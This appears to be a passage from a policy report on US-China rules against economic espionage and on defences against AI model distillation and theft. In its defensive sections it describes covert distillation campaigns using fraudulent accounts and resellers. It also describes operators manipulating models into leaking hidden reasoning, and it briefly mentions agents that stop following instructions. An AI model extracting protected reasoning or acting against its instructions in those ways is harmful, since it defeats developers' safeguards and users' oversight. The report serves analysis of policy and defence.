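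Toner calls the distillation campaigns a breach of contract, raises trade secret claims only as a possibility, and treats distillation as one of several security concerns. Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data," which describes the technique but not whether a particular use is lawful or dangerous.

The Fudan University commentary is right that no clear precedent treats distilling a competitor's model as infringement of intellectual property, and that American companies have used the technique too. But it reports Anthropic's allegation of fraudulent accounts without answering it. A company can commit fraud even if its distillation isn't theft, and the strongest legal case against the distillers concerns how they gained access to the models rather than what they learned from them.

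## What the two governments have agreed about economic espionage

American fraud and trade secret laws are of little use against a Chinese company that keeps its staff and money beyond the reach of American courts, so the US government has also tried to get China to agree to a rule between states. It had some success in September 2015, when President Xi Jinping promised that his government would not hack companies to give Chinese ones an advantage. The two countries have no comparable agreement on AI models, although their presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time.

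### Spying for security and spying for companies

The United States has promoted a rule that a government may steal a foreign company's secrets to protect its national security, but not to help its own companies compete. President Obama wrote this rule into Presidential Policy Directive 28, a January 2014 order to US intelligence agencies. It let them collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its partners and allies. A footnote added that looking for trade or sanctions violations did not count as seeking a competitive advantage.

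American officials have sometimes accepted the rule when they were the victims. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had copied records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' files. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said that his agencies would not have hesitated to do the same.

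The main argument for the distinction is that governments that know each other's strength are less likely to miscalculate, while stealing for a company has no such benefit and discourages research. The rule also suits the United States, which has many company secrets to lose and whose companies rarely need a spy agency's help. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, argued in 2013 that American complaints about Chinese economic spying were weak partly because the rule favored the United States.

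The rule concerns a government's purpose, so it allows spying that happens to help a company. In the 1990s, US agencies gathered evidence that European companies were bribing foreign officials to win contracts. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, defended this in 2000, saying that Washington took the evidence to the foreign government concerned and did not pass technology to American bidders. Some American companies may have won contracts as a result.

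AI makes a government's purpose much harder to determine. Suppose a Chinese intelligence service copied the weights of a Claude model and asked Zhipu, which has sold shares to several Chinese local governments' investment funds, to turn the model into a military hacking tool. That would be spying for national security. But the engineers who adapted the model would learn how it behaved, and Zhipu's next commercial product would probably improve. Outsiders would see only the commercial product. The Ding trial showed how hard it is to prove one engineer's intent, even with his messages in evidence, and a court is unlikely to see a ministry's messages.

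A better test would be how the state uses the weights after stealing them. Under this test, an agency is spying for security if it keeps the weights on its own computers, but not if it lets a company sell products built on them. The test also fails, though, if the agency uses the stolen model for research and shares the results with industry.

The American side has the same problem. The 2014 directive would allow a US agency to copy an unreleased DeepSeek model to find out how well it hacks. If the agency then warned OpenAI and Anthropic what to expect, the companies would also learn how good their competitor's next product was. The US government also has commercial interests, having taken a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

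### The Chinese objection

China's official position is that it opposes all hacking and that the United States calls some hacking acceptable to excuse its own. Much of the support for this objection comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. In September 2013 Brazilian television reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had targeted the network of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. In March 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* described Shotgiant, an NSA operation against Huawei. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military, and to learn how to spy on countries that bought Huawei's equipment. It copied a list of 1,400 customers, internal training documents, emails and the source code of some products.

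That source code was a trade secret, just as a model's weights are. The published documents don't show the NSA giving it to Cisco or another American competitor, so the operation seems to have complied with the American rule. But Huawei still lost its secrets, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why a company should object less to a theft because the thief didn't plan to sell what it took.

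China has also accused the United States of breaking its own rule. In December 2024, China's national computer emergency centre said that a US intelligence agency had hacked two Chinese technology organizations and stolen trade secrets. The centre published technical details the following month but, like many American accusers, did not publish enough for outsiders to confirm who was responsible. It also did not show that the agency had passed the secrets to American companies.

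President Trump has made the American position harder to defend. After meeting Xi in May 2026, he said that he had raised cyberattacks and that Xi had brought up American ones, adding, "what they do, we do too". *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a notable public concession that the two countries' conduct is equivalent. Trump did not distinguish between spying for security and spying for companies, a distinction his predecessors had defended for years.

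### What international law provides

No treaty bans espionage. Governments usually respond to it by prosecuting the spies they catch and expelling diplomats. The nearest thing to a rule on company secrets is Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which binds both countries. It requires each member to let companies prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". It defines a secret much as American and Chinese law do.

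A footnote to the TRIPS article lists breach of contract as a dishonest practice. American developers' terms forbid distillation, but the article protects only secret information, and a model's ordinary answers are not secret. TRIPS sets out the protection governments must offer under their own laws. It does not clearly forbid an intelligence service from stealing secrets in another country, and it has an exception for essential security interests. When the United States brought a World Trade Organization case against China over technology in 2018, it challenged Chinese licensing rules but not hacking.

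Scholars disagree about whether more general rules of international law forbid economic espionage. Russell Buchan, a British legal scholar, argues that breaking into computers on another state's territory violates its sovereignty, even if the intruder only copies files. Catherine Lotrionte, an American scholar, has also argued that international law already gives states grounds to act against economic spying. David Fidler found little support for this in existing law and noted that governments had rarely tried to use that law against economic spying. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method used may be. The experts could not agree on whether copying data remotely can violate sovereignty.

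The American distinction has little legal support under any of these views. If Buchan is right, the Huawei operation was as unlawful as a Chinese theft of jet-engine designs, because an intrusion violates sovereignty whatever its purpose. If the sceptics are right, neither was unlawful. Only trade law separates commercial purposes from others, and no government has tested it against a spy agency.

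Courts have had little chance to settle the question. East Timor accused Australia of bugging its cabinet offices in 2004, while the two were negotiating over undersea gas. If true, a close American ally was spying for economic gain. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with East Timor's communications with its lawyers, but the countries settled their dispute before any tribunal ruled on the bugging.

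### The promise of September 2015

In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had benefited from hacking. Two weeks before his state visit to Washington, Xi sent his senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

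The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for urgent cases. The promise was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it included no inspections, penalties or way to settle a dispute over whether either side had broken it. It also left both sides free to spy for national security, so another theft of American personnel files would not have broken it.

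Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October 2015. The leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted nearly the same wording at their summit in Turkey that November, and Australia and Canada obtained similar promises from China in 2017. China had thus repeatedly accepted, at least on paper, a rule that had been an American demand.

### Did the hacking stop?

Chinese hacking of Western companies fell sharply around this time. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. These intrusions fell from dozens a month to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. In February 2018, US intelligence agencies still reported much less Chinese activity than before the promise. However, another American security company, CrowdStrike, detected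 attempts against seven technology and pharmaceutical companies over three weeks, beginning the day after the announcement.

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't have been the original cause. American pressure could have been, since the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. Xi's own reforms may also explain the decline. His campaign against corruption made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients, and at the end of 2015 he reorganized the armed forces and put their hacking units under a new command. Much of the spying then passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect, so some of the apparent decline may reflect spying that security companies missed.

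These explanations are compatible. The promise may have mattered mostly because it gave Xi another reason to control hackers he already wanted to control. If so, it would have worked only while his interests matched the American demand.

American accusations of renewed hacking soon followed. The Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with offences that included a January 2016 theft of secrets about satellite navigation for mobile phones from the American company Trimble. The theft would have broken the promise only if the Chinese government was behind it, which prosecutors did not allege. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still hacking companies for commercial gain, one of four findings behind the tariffs imposed that year. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the two sides had agreed.

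The most explicit complaint came in December 2018. The United States charged two men with hacking dozens of technology companies, and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security's office in Tianjin. They allegedly got in through firms that manage other companies' computer systems. Britain said the campaign broke China's promises to it and to the G20. In 2021, when the United States charged three officers from the ministry's Hainan branch and a hacker, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco accused China of "flagrant disregard" of its commitments.

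China denied the accusations rather than claiming that the promise had expired or that helping its companies was a legitimate reason to hack. A government that denies breaking a rule gives the rule some recognition, although a denial is easy to make.

The two countries dealt with company insiders separately, in their Phase One trade deal of January 2020, which requires effective legal protection against the theft of trade secrets. Under the deal, China must prohibit electronic intrusion, breaches of a duty of secrecy, and persuading others to commit such breaches. These provisions cover private companies and individual employees, which the 2015 promise does not. But they concern the laws that China must have and enforce, and neither government promises in them to stop recruiting the other's engineers as spies.

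### Which AI cases the promise covers

The 2015 promise covers a theft only if the thief uses a computer network or similar means, a government carries out or knowingly supports the theft, and that government intends to help companies compete. The table applies these conditions to AI.

| Case | Government role? | Cyber-enabled theft? | Meant to help companies? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence service hacks a developer and gives the weights to a company to sell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
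| The service keeps the weights for its own hackers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A company hacks a rival without its government's knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intelligence officer pays an engineer to carry out a drive | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the recipient | Probably not |
| Linwei Ding uploads Google's files to his own account | None proven | Arguably | Yes, his own company | No |
| A company distills a model through its own paid account | No | Very doubtful | Yes | No |
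| A company distills through false accounts and officials know | Knowledge, but no proven support | Disputed | Yes | Probably not |
| A ministry pays for the false accounts | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if a company gets the answers | Arguable |

The clearest violation of the agreement would be a state stealing model weights for a company, but no government or developer has publicly confirmed such a theft. Distillation, which the American government complains about most, is much harder to fit under the agreement. A company that pays for Claude under its own name and trains on the answers has at most broken a contract. Calling that "cyber-enabled theft" would stretch the phrase to cover almost any misuse of an online service.

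The use of false accounts and stolen payment cards makes it more plausible to call the campaigns theft, but it does not establish the government's role. The three US agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 thought the campaigns had "likely" taken place with the Chinese government's awareness. The promise forbids a government to "knowingly support" theft, so a government breaks it only if it both knows about the theft and helps with it. General subsidies for an AI company would probably not count as support, but funding a particular distillation campaign would, and an official decision to shield the company from investigation in return for its data might.

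China could still argue that the 2015 agreement does not cover a model's ordinary answers, because they are neither intellectual property nor confidential. The negotiators were thinking of hackers copying blueprints, and nobody was selling AI-generated answers on a large scale at the time.

### Three summits in 2026

#### Beijing, May

Trump said after his visit to Beijing that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on AI. When reporters asked which guardrails he meant, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", as quoted in The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The White House fact sheet of 17 May covered Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef, but did not mention AI, intellectual property or espionage. Two days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue on AI, according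 to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would seek ways to keep AI models out of the hands of "nonstate actors", an aim that does not cover the governments themselves.

Tensions rose over the summer. In June, People's Daily Online accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and obstructing cooperation, in *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026). In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accepted that distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation but condemned covert, large-scale distillation aimed at stealing American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Asia Times expected intellectual property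 to be near the top of the agenda when Xi visited Washington. It also quoted the Chinese columnist Chen Xia, who predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses".

#### Washington, September

Chen was roughly right. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese list of eight outcomes includes both. Neither the announcement nor the list mentions intellectual property, distillation or the theft of models, although the three US agencies had published their accusations sixteen days before the presidents met.

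The two governments may have discussed economic espionage in private. Before the summit, Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he expected the preparatory talks to cover "both open and closed weight models", which could have included a complaint about copying closed ones. After the summit, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that discussions on "technology transfer licensing" would also continue. Licensing is a lawful way to acquire technology, so it would be a related subject, but neither government published any agreement on it.

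The White House and Chinese accounts of the talks differ in emphasis. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI. An American developer would consider blocking fraudulent accounts an ordinary precaution, but Xi may see it, like chip controls, as part of the guardedness he was criticizing. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the usual Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

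Neither side explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the governments would tell each other. According to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the United States had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security. The theft of a powerful model could qualify, especially if criminals had taken it and both countries were at risk. But if the victim suspected the other government, using the channel would mean telling that government what investigators had found.

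#### Shenzhen, November

Before the third meeting, Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the official Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

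Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account is less specific and contains only the general statement about human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) noted that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

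Again, neither side reported any discussion of taking AI models. Bessent also said the leaders had not discussed the month's most prominent spying allegation. *The New York Times* had reported that US security services suspected a woman involved with Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the allegation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised.

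Both governments had reason to stay silent about economic espionage. They wanted to protect a trade truce, and the United States had already put trade ahead of a spying dispute once. CSIS reports that in December 2025 US officials paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against telephone networks, because they feared damaging a trade deal. Safety is also easier to discuss, since neither side has to admit to anything.

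### Does a norm exist?

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, whether or not it is law, that draws complaint or punishment when broken. One test for a norm is whether the two governments have accepted the same wording, whether they complain about breaches, whether breaches are punished, and whether anyone has changed their conduct because of it.

| | State hacking for companies | Theft by insiders | Unauthorized distillation |
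|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | Yes, since 2015 | In trade agreements and similar national laws, but no promise about state recruitment | None |
| Complaint at breach | Yes, from both sides | Yes, mostly through prosecutions | Yes, but the sides disagree about what is wrong |
| Punishment | Charges, some sanctions, and tariffs that also had other grounds | Regular prison sentences | No court judgment; government action has only begun |
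| Changed conduct | A fall, then a partial return | Little clear evidence | Reported volumes rose during 2026 |
| Norm? | Yes, but weak | Against private theft, yes; against state recruitment, hardly | Not yet |

Among forms of economic espionage, hacking for commercial advantage comes closest to breaking a real norm. Both governments use the language of their 2015 agreement, and China's December 2024 complaint about stolen trade secrets suggests that it also finds the norm useful. But none of the Chinese intelligence officers charged with such hacking has stood trial in the United States, and with so little punishment for violations, the norm depends heavily on each side's wish to keep it.

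The two countries agree that an employee who steals a company's files commits a crime, even if they disagree about particular cases. They have not agreed that a government must refrain from encouraging the theft. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine secrets by cultivating a General Electric engineer, whom he invited to China to give a talk. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years. He went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. He was punished under American criminal law, and the 2015 promise would probably not have covered his main method.

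The two governments do not yet agree on what counts as an offence in distillation. Washington objects to covert copying of American models. China's commerce ministry replies that American companies also train on Chinese models, which is more a complaint about double standards than a demand that everyone stop. The amount of distillation Anthropic reported grew between February and September 2026, although part of the increase may reflect better detection.

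The two governments would be more likely to reach an agreement on distillation if it covered deception instead of copying. Kratsios has accepted that some distillation is legitimate, and China's competition law already forbids companies to obtain a competitor's data by fraud or by bypassing technical controls. Both governments could therefore condemn the use of false identities and stolen access keys without deciding who owns a model's answers. Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, and the G20 has already extended the 2015 promise to more countries. But the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, and Kratsios has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

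## What companies can do to protect their models

The US and Chinese governments have no agreement on distillation, so for now developers depend on their own defences. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could also solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). But CNAS argues that no company or government agency has enough information, authority or incentive to stop distillation on its own.

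### Regional bans and identity checks

A ban on sales protects everything a model can do, because a company needs an account to distill the model. But Anthropic's ban on sales to China also shuts out students and programmers who have no interest in building a competitor, and many of them buy access through resellers.

Identity checks make the ban harder to get around. In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. But students and new companies are the customers least likely to have the records needed to pass a strict check. As Toner told the Senate, AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

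These measures fail mainly because accounts are cheap to replace. CloseAI, a reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, according to CNAS. Bans therefore make resold access more expensive without ending it. If the price rose enough, students would probably stop buying it before a large AI company did.

### Detecting unusual use

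Developers can also look for signs of copying in an account's prompts, payment source, request origins and activity over time. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for careful data analysis. It is harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

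Resellers can mix distillation requests with ordinary ones, but they cannot hide the prompts, because the model must receive them to answer. Detection still takes time, and the distiller keeps whatever it collected before the developer noticed.

A more basic difficulty is that copying is rare. Suppose a developer has 100,000 accounts and 1 in 1,000 is used for copying. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers.

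| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All accounts | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged accounts, or 8.7 per cent, are copying the model. If the developer banned every flagged account automatically, it would lose more than ten honest customers for each copier it stopped. The copiers could come back under new names, while an honest business that had built a product on the API might have to shut that product down.

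Catching more copiers would barely help. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 9.1 per cent of the accounts it flagged would belong to copiers. To raise that share to 90 per cent, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 honest accounts to about 1 in 10,000.

A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 copiers and 10 honest customers among the flagged accounts if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the mistakes would overlap. A research group that tests models sends thousands of similar prompts in a short time, and may look like a copier on every measure. A flag is therefore a good reason to have an employee examine the account, ask for identification or limit its speed, but not to ban it automatically. Looking for groups of linked accounts also reduces false alarms, since few honest customers share payment details and timing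 with hundreds of strangers. A reseller's ordinary customers are the exception, and they would lose access along with the copiers if the company banned the whole group.

### Hiding the reasoning

The best recent results concern reasoning traces, which developers hide or summarize. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries (O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

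Hiding the traces works only if customers cannot get the model to reveal them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that had begun by early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. By November OpenAI had added checks for leaked reasoning and stricter limits on how customers could reuse it. In the company's internal tests, which covered only the attacks it thought to try, O'Shei reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

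Anthropic reported a similar improvement on 12 October. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" suggesting that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That is the same range, so the percentage probably describes reasoning text rather than everything distillers collect. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (2026) describes a fall in "suspected" extraction. This is a useful caution because Anthropic cannot count extraction it fails to recognize.

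The difference between a 90 and a 99 per cent cut matters a great deal. DeepSeek's alleged requests over two weeks in July totalled roughly 121 to 303 billion tokens. If all of that had been reasoning text, a 90 per cent cut would leave 12 to 30 billion tokens, several times what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.2 to 3 billion, less than DeepSeek used.

Hiding a model's reasoning does not stop a competitor from training on its final answers or using Claude to grade the work of the competitor's own model. It also hurts honest users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a customer who sees it can stop the agent before it deletes something. A summary of the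 reasoning helps somewhat, but may leave out the step where the agent went wrong.

### Altering the answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. The suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies recommended telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not suspected distillers, who could otherwise find a way around them.

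The Next Web objected that each false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. In the example above, 999 of the 1,094 customers with altered answers would be honest. Secrecy also keeps the developer from learning of its mistakes. A customer who loses an account will complain, and the company can correct the error, but a customer who gets slightly worse code may blame the model. SecureWorld adds that because the advice is now public, any heavy user may wonder whether its answers have been downgraded.

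Three months before the agencies recommended secrecy to the whole industry, Anthropic had tried something similar for another purpose. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included hidden safeguards that made the model less effective at some AI development work. It expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (quoted in Willison 2026). Its safeguards against distillation were visible to users. After a backlash, a spokesperson apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner. But it accepted that users should know which safeguards applied to them and why (statement reproduced in Willison 2026).

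The agencies also reported that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality tests to detect such countermeasures, which weakens the case for secrecy. A well-organized distiller might notice a change that an honest customer, who never tests for it, would miss. Developers could limit the harm by making only changes that leave the answer correct and equally useful, such as variations in style. Shallower reasoning is harder to defend because it gives a customer who has paid full price a worse product.

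### Limiting the release

A developer can restrict its strongest model to a small group of customers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available but restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer with few customers can vet each one thoroughly and is more likely to notice unusual behaviour.

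A limited release protects only the abilities that the public version withholds, so a distiller could still learn ordinary coding from Fable. For the withheld abilities, it may work well, since Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to distill Fable's hacking skills. But honest security researchers outside the chosen group also lose access to those abilities, and the developer gives up sales. Restricted access can also leak. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors had obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

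### Sharing information between competitors

A distiller can spread its requests over several developers, so each sees only a small part of the campaign. In spring 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information on distillation attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety and security. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* called this step unlikely for such close competitors. xAI was not a member of the forum as of June, according to CNAS, which also wants the forum to include routing services such as OpenRouter.

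CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, modelled on one that internet companies use against terrorist content. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. Two companies that see the same data get the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other the original. Since distillers vary their prompts, the companies would also need codes that show when two texts are similar but not identical.

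Antitrust and privacy law make companies cautious about sharing information on distillation. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce it, said that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. But those measures were aimed at malware and break-ins, whereas a distiller misuses a service that the developer sells. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, limits what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unclear whether this covers regular sharing across an industry.

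CNAS wants the two agencies to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts, but not personal information about legitimate users. Official guidance can clarify the existing exceptions but cannot widen them. The September advisory also called for more sharing but, as SecureWorld points out, did not specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection companies would have.

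The antitrust concern has some substance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to build competing models, and a joint list of suspects could help them keep out lawful competitors as well as fraudulent ones. A joint list would also spread mistakes, because a customer wrongly flagged by one developer can normally go to another, but not if all three act on the same flag. Sharing technical signs and leaving each company to investigate for itself carries less of this risk than a joint list.

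### What clouds and resellers can see

Developers often lack the information they need to protect their models because customers buy access from another seller. CNAS compares what each kind of seller can see with the reasons that seller has to act.

| Seller | What it can see | Reason to stop distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its own API | Prompts, account details, network origin and behaviour | Strong, because the copy may compete with its own model |
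| Cloud company | The same, for models it hosts | Weaker, because it profits from many developers' models |
| Routing service | Which customer is behind a request | Weak, because it earns more by handling more requests |
| Unauthorized reseller | Sometimes everything, sometimes only the sale | None, because its business depends on concealment |

Cloud companies may have little incentive to stop Chinese models from learning from Claude, because they can sell both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot alongside American ones. Amazon also guarantees that it does not share customers' prompts or the models' answers with the models' developers, which makes distillation harder for those developers to detect. A hospital or bank may choose Amazon because of this guarantee, so dropping it would harm many honest customers to catch a few distillers. The cloud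 company could instead check for distillation itself and tell developers only about signs of abuse, but its contracts with them may not make clear whose job that is.

A routing service is not obliged to tell a developer which customer is behind a request. OpenRouter has a setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but the customer decides whether to use it. A developer could refuse to supply a routing service that does not check its customers, which would give the service a commercial reason to cooperate. Refusing would not help against customers who run free routing software on their own computers, where no outside company holds records.

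### Suing the resellers

Cloud companies can sue resellers who abuse their customers' accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. People had used the service to make deepfake images of others without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, according to CNAS. Microsoft later announced that the court had let it seize a website central to the operation.

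A developer could use the same approach against resellers that supply distillers, although the case did not involve distillation. A US court can order American companies to hand over a web address or stop hosting a service, even if the operator never appears in court. This interrupts the business, but CNAS warns that resellers can start again under a new company name.

Getting money from them is much harder. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce an American judgment on the basis of reciprocity, as a court in Wuhan did in 2017, but they can refuse if they find it contrary to China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A court might well refuse to enforce a judgment against a company that Beijing regards as the victim of an American smear. A small reseller may also have little money to collect and no property in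 the United States.

Lawsuits against resellers are useful mainly for obtaining court orders and identifying who was behind the accounts. They are also legally simpler than suing an AI company for distillation. A developer that can prove a reseller used stolen access keys does not have to persuade a court that it owns its model's answers, or show how much a competitor's model gained from them.

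## What the US government can do, and how China answers

When a developer shuts down a reseller, the AI company behind it only has to find another. The US government can do far more damage. It can cut a company off from American technology, freeze its property or charge its engineers with crimes. It has used several of these powers in response to trade secret theft, but as of early December 2026 it was not publicly known to have blacklisted or sanctioned any company for distillation.

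### The available tools

| Tool | What the government must establish | What it does | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Probable cause to charge, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Prison and fines, if a US court can reach the accused | Several insiders convicted; no known charges over distillation |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe a party has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | Requires a licence to supply the party with US-controlled goods, software or technology | Zhipu in January 2025, over military links |
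| PAIPA | A presidential finding of significant trade secret theft that seriously threatens the country | At least five of twelve sanctions on a foreign organization | A Russian broker in February 2026; five entities linked to Linwei Ding in October |
| Emergency-powers sanctions | A national emergency, declared by the president, over a foreign threat | Freezes property and forbids transactions | An existing order on hacking, used against the Russian broker; none on distillation |
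| Limits on remote computing | Knowledge that chips will serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Requires a licence for the chips, even outside China | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Diplomatic pressure | Nothing | Warns other governments and Beijing | A State Department cable in April 2026 |

An indictment does little to someone who stays in China, apart from making foreign travel risky. For this reason, a plan for punishing distillers that Just Security published in March 2026 ranks criminal charges behind other tools.

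The Entity List has a much lower threshold. The Commerce Department needs only "specific and articulable facts", and a committee of officials from several departments votes on each addition. But the list might not cover what distillers buy. According to CNAS, the department does not currently treat cloud computing or answers sent through an API as "controlled items". A listing would require American companies to screen their customers and would damage the listed company's reputation, but it might not prohibit a developer from selling answers to that company. Anthropic's own sales policy restricts a listed Chinese company's access to Claude more than the Entity List does. CNAS wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate this kind of remote access.

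Listed companies have also found other ways to get computing power. Some have rented it through intermediaries or carried their training data to data centres abroad, and others have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. It then suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

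PAIPA took effect in January 2023, but the government did not use it for three years. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the first case. Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools that his employer sold only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them for cryptocurrency to a Russian broker, which the Treasury identified as Operation Zero of St Petersburg. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

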